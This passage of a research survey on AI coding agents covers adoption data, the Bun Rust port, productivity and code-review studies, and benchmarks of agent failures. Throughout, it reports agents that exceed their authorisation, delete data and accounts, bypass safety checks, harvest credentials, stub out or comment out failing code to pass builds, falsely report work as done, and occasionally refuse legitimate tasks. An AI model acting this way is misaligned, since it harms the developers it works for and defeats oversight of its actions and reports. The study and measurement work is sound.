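Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something needs correction. The data fit that account but don't establish it. Only very heavy users reach 750 sessions, and they may have worked differently from the start. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Automatic approval could also have risen because of what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. The approval figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most plans.

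Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it does this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 12% of stops are to request missing credentials or access. In a headless run, nobody is there to choose an approach or provide the access.

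These figures all come from interactive sessions, and so do the data in Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The autonomy study's second dataset may represent pipelines better. It is a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's API. Claude classified the calls and judged that 73% came from agents with a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.

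Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. But a customer may review the agent's work later, which the data would not capture. Anthropic also cannot reliably link separate calls from the same run, so the data does not show how long unattended agents work or how often they finish the job.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

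*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust. Claude Code runs on Bun. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory-management mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. In May 2026, Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days.

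Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so this is a vendor's account of its own product, although it includes a long list of things that went wrong.

Sumner ran about 50 of Claude Code's "dynamic workflows", which are scripted loops that distribute tasks among many agents and are unrelated to GitHub's workflow files. Before translating any code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. One of the loops worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting it on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the repository.

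Within a loop, one agent wrote a change, two or more reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer found code that had compiled without errors but would free a block of memory while another component was still using it, and then free it again.

The first full translation did not compile. After the agents resolved circular dependencies between its parts, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. The loops used these errors as a queue of tasks, then did the same with failing tests. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, so the tests that had checked the Zig version could also check the Rust one. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The number of test files that failed in CI fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port after the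 whole suite passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

Several things went wrong along the way:

- Two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a copy of the repository began setting aside and resetting one another's changes. Sumner added instructions that banned the Git commands responsible.
- When the task was to make everything compile, agents replaced some of the failing functions with empty stubs. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.
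- Some tests deliberately exhaust a machine's network connections or write gigabytes to disk. Sumner used operating-system limits on memory and processor time because, he writes, this "needed stronger isolation than 'please'". The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The tests also missed some differences between the two versions. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the translated code put a necessary operation inside a debugging check. Zig runs such an operation in every build, but Rust removes it from release builds, so a feature of the development server worked in testing and broke for users. In another, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.

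The model usage for the port cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but no comparison exists to test that estimate. The port appears to be in use. Sumner says that Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun release in his own copy of Claude Code.

The agents worked without approval for each step, but Sumner monitored the process for most of the 11 days and corrected the loops when he found a problem. He could not read a million added lines, so he checked whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies and compared many passages himself. He also had a working original and a very thorough test suite, which a team asking agents for a new feature usually lacks.

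### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

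Among the 564 developers with enough active months to analyse, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that adoption raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

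The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

The larger change was in who checked the work:

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
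| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merge rate | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the unmerged share grew from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that revert earlier changes declined slightly. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the data support that limited claim. However, reverts do not capture every defect, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only much later.

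### From code to releases

After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before people use the software. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these later stages, using public activity and internal Microsoft usage data. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Interactive" agents work alongside a developer who supervises them.

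| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Interactive agents, all | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Code, interactive | 981% | 199% | 145% | 29% |
| Codex, interactive | 793% | 94% | 62% | 0.2% |
| Asynchronous agents, all | 658% | 34% | 72% | not estimated |
| Codex, asynchronous | 550% | 31% | 80% | not estimated |

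The paper's headline figure of 180% more coding activity is the sum of the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and asynchronous agents on commits. The corresponding 30% increase in releases includes only the first two, because asynchronous agents cannot publish a release themselves.

The Codex figures also suggest that the averages may not apply to every agent. Interactive Codex users made almost twice as many commits as before, with no measurable rise in releases. The difference from Claude Code may come from the tools or from the people who chose them, and the study cannot separate the two.

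Part of the measured increase may arise because developers happen to try new tools during busy periods. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a widely used packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that entire rise is bias, most of the effect of interactive agents remains.

The results from the single company and from GitHub are compatible. He and colleagues measured pull requests but not releases, and Demirer and colleagues also find large gains in pull requests. The two papers differ on why the gains grow over time. At the company, output rose as each developer's total use grew, but the researchers could not separate this from improvements in the models. Among the earliest Claude Code adopters on GitHub, the effect held steady for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which suggests that better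 models matter more than practice.

Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new applications in four app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The marketplace data do not cover software that companies write for internal use.

### Surveys and developers' own estimates

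Surveys give the highest figures for adoption. He et al. cite Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily, and Google's 2025 DORA report, which put adoption at 90%. These figures are weak evidence of how common unattended work is, because a developer who accepts autocomplete suggestions and one who leaves an agent running overnight would both count as daily users.

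Developers can also misjudge their own speed. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog analysis updated in October 2026, describes an early 2025 trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced developers working on familiar code took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR's later estimates are not reliable enough to establish the current effect. The trial is still a good reason to distrust survey answers about time saved.

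Much of the apparent disagreement between sources arises because they measure different things. Surveys record who uses the tools and how people feel about them, vendors' logs record what happens during a session, and repository data record the output. For example, a developer can truthfully report daily use and produce twice as many pull requests, yet release no more software than before.

### Why review becomes the bottleneck

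Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. Their estimate of how easily extra code can replace that effort, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25. A value of 1 or more would mean that ever more code could keep raising output. At 0.25, the two are strong complements, and the gain at the next stage is

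G = [θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which the amount of code grows, G is the factor by which the next stage's output grows, and θ is the fraction of a very small gain in code that passes through to the next stage. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The formula is simplified because it holds human effort constant, while companies can hire reviewers or automate part of the review.

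At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developers. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

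Studies disagree on whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. He and colleagues found no increase. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. That analysis excludes changes that nobody reviewed, and there are many of them. In an open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Such pull requests were approved faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members.

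The lack of review may be concentrated among the heaviest users of automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors whom they call "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. The group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so some of these people were already merging work that nobody else had reviewed.

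## Failures recorded in session logs, bug reports and commits

Some developers publish their conversations with agents, and developers also file bug reports when something goes badly wrong. These records are better evidence of what an agent got wrong while working than merge rates and review counts, which show only what happened to its work. Two studies from 2026 analyse such records. The failures they describe arose in ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

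### How the session study identified failures

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most (14,789) came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as text files, which some developers commit to public repositories. The other 5,785 came from developers who agreed to public logging through a similar tool, Entire.io. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest at the command line, mostly in Claude Code.

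Tang and colleagues count a failure, which they call a misalignment episode, only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. Their count therefore leaves out problems that the developer quietly fixed or never noticed.

GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, read each session and produced 29,896 candidate episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it rejected almost half of them. In many of the rejected candidates, GPT-5.4 had reported that the agent failed to do something, but the agent might have done it outside the log. In others, it had flagged behaviour that the developer had not complained about. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

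GPT-5.4 then labelled the symptom, cause, damage and resolution of each episode, using categories that two of the researchers had developed from samples. On 100 episodes that the researchers also labelled, its labels matched theirs 84% of the time for symptoms, 72% for causes and 64% for the severity of the damage.

### What went wrong in the sessions

The table gives the share of episodes with each symptom. An episode can have several symptoms, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

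| Symptom | All | Editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating a developer's constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | The developer asked for a minimal change to one database column, and the agent built a full migration workflow |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | The developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling, with no way to go to the next page |
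| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | The agent reported that all ten parts of a task were complete, but the feature failed because a database column was missing |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | The agent added a test that expected the wrong year from an existing function |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | The agent blamed outdated settings for a build failure that came from the project's own source files |
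| Self-initiated overreach | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | The developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format |
| Operational error | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | The agent used command syntax that the developer's shell did not accept |

Constraint violations, the most common symptom, range from trivial to severe. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. In one of the worst cases, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent repeatedly edited the project's Terraform settings, which define the cloud services that Terraform creates, and these edits either replaced the database of user accounts or risked replacing it. The developer reported that one edit had destroyed existing user data and that the next would have deleted the accounts again. Tang and colleagues write that the agent should have inferred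 the constraint once the data loss was visible, so this category includes at least one case where the developer may not have stated the rule in advance.

Faulty code is much less prominent at the command line than in editors, while constraint violations are more prominent. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause of these differences.

The causes are harder to establish:

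| Cause | Share of episodes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | 36.49% | The agent received a clear instruction and did not follow it |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | The log shows the failure but not its source |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | The request was ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent |
| Premature action | 11.11% | The agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project |
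| Scope overreach | 9.47% | The agent expanded the task |
| Context loss | 4.30% | The agent did not carry an earlier decision forward |
| Default-driven override | 2.44% | The agent followed its usual practice over an explicit preference |

The category "instruction-following failure" covers cases in which the instruction was clear and no more specific cause applied. It accounts for 73.68% of the cause labels on constraint violations, but there the label mostly restates the symptom.

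In 44.10% of the episodes in which the agent misread the developer's intent, the request had an important gap. Someone who writes a prompt for a pipeline can fill such gaps in advance. A better prompt is less likely to help when the agent ignores an instruction that was already clear, so the operator then needs a control that the harness enforces.

### Damage and recovery

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one per 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse.

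The last figure is uncertain because GPT-5.4 and the researchers agreed less on severity than on any other label. When Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions, they reported only that the hard-to-reverse share stayed below 2%.

In most of the 11 episodes, an agent exceeded its explicit authorisation. One agent finalised a release without confirmation. Another rewrote the repository's history and deleted uncommitted work, and a third downgraded core packages in an environment for fine-tuning a machine-learning model. Five episodes affected systems outside the project.

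Damage also spread further at the command line than in editors. Of the command-line episodes with system damage, 31.03% affected the state of the project, such as its branches or live deployments, and 7.82% affected outside systems. In editors, the figures were 12.70% and 1.60%. Command-line agents more often handle deployment and version control, so they have more opportunities to cause such damage.

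Only 9.33% of episodes have a visible resolution in the logs, partly because developers report failures more readily than they confirm fixes. Of these 1,504 episodes, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, 5.52% with the developer taking over, and 2.99% with the agent correcting itself.

The rate of self-correction is low partly because the study's definition of an episode normally excludes mistakes that an agent notices and repairs before anyone complains. The figures show that developers caught many problems the agents had missed, but not that agents are incapable of correcting themselves.

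The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of faulty implementations and wrong diagnoses declined. Because the overall rate fell, the growing share of constraint violations does not necessarily mean that agents violate constraints more often than before. Some of the overall decline may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message.

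Failures also tend to recur within a repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. This could be because problems in the project remain unresolved or because some developers complain more readily than others.

### Safety failures in bug reports

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for more serious failures in 16,586 issues from the GitHub repositories of 13 coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789, of which three people confirmed 547. The reviewers removed installation problems, feature requests and ordinary bugs with no effect on the user's systems.

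Al Hasan and Biswas used these issues and 185 research papers to build a taxonomy of 33 failure types. The table below lists twelve of the more frequent ones. An issue can belong to several types.

| Type | Issues | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | 221 | 40.4% | Ignoring an explicit instruction |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Permanently deleting data, code or system files without authorisation |
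| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Getting around access rules or leaving the permitted directory |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | Losing track of the project's state or of earlier constraints |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | Claiming to have done something without evidence of doing it |
| Fabrication | 53 | 9.7% | Producing false evidence, such as an invented test log |
| False assurance | 50 | 9.1% | Presenting unsafe or unverified work as reliable |
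| Secrets leakage | 44 | 8.0% | Exposing credentials or other sensitive data |
| Insecure practices | 41 | 7.5% | Writing code that works but has security weaknesses |
| Inconsistency | 34 | 6.2% | Explaining the code in a way that contradicts it |
| Architectural degradation | 25 | 4.6% | Introducing serious design flaws or needless complexity |
| Environment corruption | 24 | 4.4% | Breaking the developer's machine or the deployment process |

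"Deception" and "fabrication" describe the agent's output, and Al Hasan and Biswas make no claim about intent. Less common failures include exhausting a machine's resources (14 issues), hiding an error instead of fixing it (13), refusing a legitimate task (12), corrupting data (10) and calling functions that don't exist (10). A few types, such as vulnerable dependencies and brittle configuration, appear only in the research papers.

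Several types of failure occurred together in one issue. A developer told Claude Code to add code to a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a cloud platform, without changing any existing code. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had undone the edit. It had also added a library without checking that the platform supported it, which caused a crash, and the developer had to restore an earlier version.

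Al Hasan and Biswas rated severity on a five-point scale based on the damage and the work needed to repair it. They rated 150 issues "critical", the highest category, and 176 "high", the next highest. Together these made up 59.6% of the issues. Three quarters of the issues (411) involved degraded systems, 170 involved data loss, 101 a security breach and 48 financial loss. In one of the financial cases, an agent set up a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer discovered it six months later from a bill of $2,400.

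More than 65% of the issues arose during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with an agent's authority to change things. That is plausible, but their data cannot establish it. Developers may use agents for bug fixing more than for anything else, and the dataset has no count of successful repairs. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate how likely each task is to fail.

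Its claim that agents rarely fail safely has a similar weakness, because users would have little reason to file a safety report about an agent that stopped and asked for help.

The causes in the bug reports resemble those in the session logs. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 issues (44.6%) to the agent giving too little priority to an explicit instruction. The similarity suggests that failing to follow instructions is a real problem and not an artefact of one dataset. Bug reports seldom include the full prompt or a record of what happened inside the agent, so they don't explain why the problem occurs. The researchers examined 15 issues more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness around it.

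### How selection affects the results

The two studies give very different impressions of severity. Fewer than 10% of the episodes in the session logs caused any system damage, while almost 60% of the confirmed issues were of high or critical severity. Most of that gap probably comes from how the cases reached the researchers. A developer can object to an unwanted edit in a few words, but filing a bug report takes more effort, so people are more likely to do it after losing a day's work.

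The session logs are also biased, because they come from people who use particular logging tools and are willing to publish their conversations. Private company projects are scarce in both datasets. The bug reports are concentrated in a few active projects, especially Claude Code, which is popular and has a busy issue tracker, so it would receive many reports even if it failed less often than its competitors. The bug reports extend only to January 2026, so they describe older models than those in use today.

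The session study found 0.132 episodes per user message in editors and 0.051 at the command line. Tang and colleagues also cite Baumann and colleagues' earlier analysis of the Entire.io sessions, in which users pushed back in 41% of turns. The two measures define the problem differently and cover different sets of sessions, but the size of the gap still shows how much an apparent failure rate depends on what researchers count.

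Baumann and colleagues also found that only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into final commits. Developers discard code for many reasons, including a change of plan, so the discarded share is not a failure rate either. But a search of finished commits misses much of the code that agents wrote.

### Exposed credentials

The 44 issues under secrets leakage give a limited view of how agents expose credentials. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to investigate a service's authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine, took secrets from a local settings file and used them in a request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. It treated access to the file as permission to use its contents. The appropriate fix is to block the agent from accessing such files, or to require approval before it reads or sends a secret.

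Not all 44 issues involved credentials, because the category also covers other sensitive data and text that a model has memorised from its training material. Al Hasan and Biswas and their annotators counted user reports and had no comparison group of developers working without agents, so their figure can't show whether agents leak credentials more often than people do. To find out, researchers would have to run the same secret scanner on comparable commits with and without agent involvement, and check how many of the detected credentials were real.

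An issue tracker is also likely to omit failures that have no visible symptoms. If an agent puts a working key into a configuration file, the program runs normally and the developer sees no problem to report.

### Packages that nobody owns

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a risk from `llms.txt` and `llms-full.txt`, files that some websites provide to help agents read their contents. An agent may find the name of a package to install in these files and assume that the package has a trustworthy owner. If nobody has registered the name, anyone can claim it and choose what the agent downloads. The website's operator can fix this by registering the name or removing the reference.

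According to TechRadar, researchers examined 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 of these files. On 120 of the domains (about 1.9%), one file contained at least one reference to an unregistered package or domain name.

According to the headline, Claude, Codex and Hermes, another AI tool, installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. The scan measures only how many sites offered an opening for this. It does not measure how often agents read the files, how often they install what they find, or how many companies were affected.

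A model can also invent a package name. Al Hasan and Biswas cite a test in which 16 models invented more than 205,000 distinct package names across 576,000 code samples. Yet only one of the 547 confirmed issues concerned an invented package. This may be because installing a non-existent package normally produces an error, which the agent or developer can correct at once. If somebody has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the mistake may go unnoticed.

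### Which failures are worse in a headless run

A false report of success is more serious when no person reads it. In the ten-part task, the developer discovered the missing database column by using the feature. In a pipeline, the next step might accept the agent's message and a normal exit status, and publish the release.

Hidden errors are similarly dangerous in a repair workflow. One user reported that Claude Code had dealt with mismatched data types by commenting out the code that raised the error. A pipeline that accepts any repair that makes the build pass would accept this change, even though the fault remains. The empty stubs in the Bun port also avoided the problem instead of fixing it, but Sumner was there to notice them.

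Ambiguous requests are also harder for an unattended agent to handle, because it has nobody to ask. The developer who received infinite scrolling could explain the misunderstanding in the next message. An unattended agent would have put its interpretation into the pull request, and a later agent might have built on it. Overreach is riskier too, because a headless run with write access may commit an unwanted change that a developer in an editor could undo immediately, and the commit may start other workflows.

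Destructive operations and violations of access limits have the greatest potential for harm. In the case of the deleted user accounts, the developer saw from an error message that the agent was about to repeat the deletion, and told it to stop and plan a recovery. A headless run has no developer watching, so it needs a permission rule or a restricted credential to block the second deletion, and preferably the first as well. Unnecessary cloud services can also go unnoticed for longer in a headless run, especially if a scheduled workflow creates them repeatedly.

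Catching some failures depends less on a person's attention. When a command is malformed, the shell returns an error to the agent, which can try again. The agent corrected itself in 20.21% of operational errors with a visible resolution, far more often than for failures in general. Faulty code may also fail a test before anyone merges it, if the test covers the fault and the agent cannot weaken the test.

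The session study's method would miss most failures in headless runs because it normally records an episode only when the developer objects in a second message. Its 517 Codex sessions had a median of one user message. A run with a single instruction could delete the wrong files and still have no recorded episode. To measure failures in headless runs, researchers have to inspect the results.

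## Controlled tests of agents on ordinary tasks

Session logs and bug reports show a failure only if somebody noticed it and complained. In a controlled test, researchers give agents a prepared task, record what the agents do and inspect the result themselves. Because the researchers know how many runs they started, they can calculate failure rates. Those rates depend heavily on the tasks, and researchers often choose ones that give an agent a good opportunity to fail. The tasks are harmless requests of the kind developers make every day, with no attacker involved.

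### How researchers detect a scope violation

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which an agent can finish the task properly but could also do more than the task calls for. In one, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file with the only copy of the production database address and API key. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

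A test that scores only task completion would pass this run, because the trash is gone and the test doesn't check what else changed.

Qu and colleagues therefore define "traps" for each scenario in advance, such as deleting the settings file. After the run, a program checks whether any trap's conditions were met, using a log of shell commands, the agent's own event log, and snapshots of the files before and after. The event log is needed because agents read and edit many files with built-in tools that bypass the shell. An action counts as overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a sensitive place on a predefined list, such as SSH keys.

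Two people re-examined 50 runs and confirmed 19 of the 25 that the program had flagged, so the reported rates are probably somewhat high. They found no violations that it had missed, but they could see its verdicts. The program also cannot detect changes in places it doesn't record, such as a remote service.

### Scope violations by agent and type

Qu and colleagues ran four agents with six models, about 7,500 runs in total. Three of the models worked in all four agents:

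| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The harness made more difference than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to stop and ask before continuing. That caution did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The completion rates differ by only five percentage points, so they do not show how much the violation rates differ.

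In each of the three vendors' agents, the vendor's own model had the highest rate. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 13.8% in Codex, just above GLM-4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 16.9% in Gemini CLI. All six models now have successors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.6 date from 2025, and the other three from early 2026. Qu and colleagues ran the agents with their permission gates disabled, so the rates do not predict what happens under Claude Code's auto mode or `dontAsk`.

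The rates by type come from a repeat of the experiment. The Claude Code column appears to cover only GLM-4.6, because its total matches that model's repeat run.

| Type of violation | Scenarios | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing personal data | 10 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Changing configuration beyond the task | 20 | 45.0% | 20.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
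| Bypassing a safety check | 30 | 36.7% | 25.6% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Collecting credentials | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| Installing or changing packages | 25 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| Deleting too much in a cleanup | 25 | 8.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| Exceeding the task in Git | 30 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 1.7% |
| Destroying data | 25 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| All 24 types | 500 | 12.4% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 2.3% |

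Each type has 10 to 30 scenarios, so a few runs can change a percentage considerably. The table omits the type with the highest rates, in which files change after they are checked but before they are used, because most of the program's false alarms occurred in that type.

### Stating the limits in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what it may touch. Qu and colleagues tested this in Claude Code by running a smaller set of 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph that spelled out the permitted scope. Removing the paragraph raised the rate from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6.

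They see this mainly as a warning to other researchers. If the prompt lists the boundaries, the test measures whether the agent can follow a list, though real users rarely provide one. An operator configuring a pipeline, however, could list the boundaries in the prompt.

The benefit may be small, though. In the full set, where the scenarios also varied in other ways, the rate for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 percentage points lower with explicit limits than with none, and the difference was not statistically significant. Results from the smaller set also varied between rounds. Without the paragraph, MiniMax-M2.7 had a rate of 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another with different random settings.

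### Boundary violations in routine coding work

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on plainer tasks: completing a function, deleting or moving code, and running or testing a function. Its benchmark has about 7,400 samples from 115 Python repositories and covers 11 kinds of misbehaviour. The agents were OpenHands, smolagents and Agno, which are open source and were run with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and Claude Code, which was run with Sonnet 4.5. All four models date from 2025 and have successors.

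A program detects changes to code and files by comparing them with the originals. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, assesses the other kinds from the run's log. It agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of decisions about changes to the environment but only 72.0% of decisions about whether the agent had met the task's requirements.

The figures below are for tasks in which the agent only had to run or test a function:

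| Misbehaviour | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands, GPT-5 | OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | smolagents, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the environment unnecessarily | 28.0% | 16.5% | 53.0% | 2.5% |
| Created unrequested files | 79.0% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 41.0% |
| Changed unrelated files | 8.5% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 10.5% |
| Used excessive resources | 19.0% | 15.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Read too few files or too many | 73.5% | 61.5% | 97.5% | 51.0% |
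| Did not meet the task | 0.5% | 31.5% | 50.0% | 11.5% |

The 53.0% is the highest rate of environment changes in the study. Typical changes include installing packages and switching the repository to another version of its code. On a developer's laptop, these changes are often only a nuisance, but in a pipeline, a later step may run in the altered environment.

Claude Code failed 0.5% of these tasks but changed the environment unnecessarily in 28.0%. Ranking the agents by completion score would put it far above the others and leave out most of what it did wrong.

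Some of the categories are broad enough to include behavior that does little harm. An agent that leaves a small test script behind is counted as creating an unrequested file, and one that reads an extra source file fails the reading check. The rates for environment changes and unrelated files are better measures of risk.

### What written rules and restricted tools changed

Do and colleagues also tried several remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was a set of written rules about scope and careful reading. Another gave the agent five special-purpose tools, such as one that replaces only the body of a single function. Their own system, CODE-KIT, uses a second model to select only the rules and tools that suit the task. The average below covers all 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including failure to do what the task required.

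| Remedy | smolagents, average | OpenHands, average | smolagents, environment changes | OpenHands, environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77% | 18.19% | 6.50% | 26.17% |
| Written rules | 13.02% | 17.04% | 8.33% | 17.61% |
| Special tools | 10.54% | 15.79% | 2.00% | 18.39% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.11% | 12.31% | 7.39% | 16.39% |

CODE-KIT reduced the average by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. Do and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough because the agent keeps the same broad tools. The averages support this conclusion, but the results for environment changes are less clear. The written rules alone cut these changes by about a third in OpenHands, and CODE-KIT slightly increased them in smolagents.

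CODE-KIT also leaves the agent's shell and ordinary file editor available, so the agent can bypass the special tools. Progent, a separate system, enforces hard permission limits during the run. With it, environment changes fell to 2.50% in smolagents and 12.22% in OpenHands. Do and colleagues caution that these results are not directly comparable with the others.

### Code that works but is not secure

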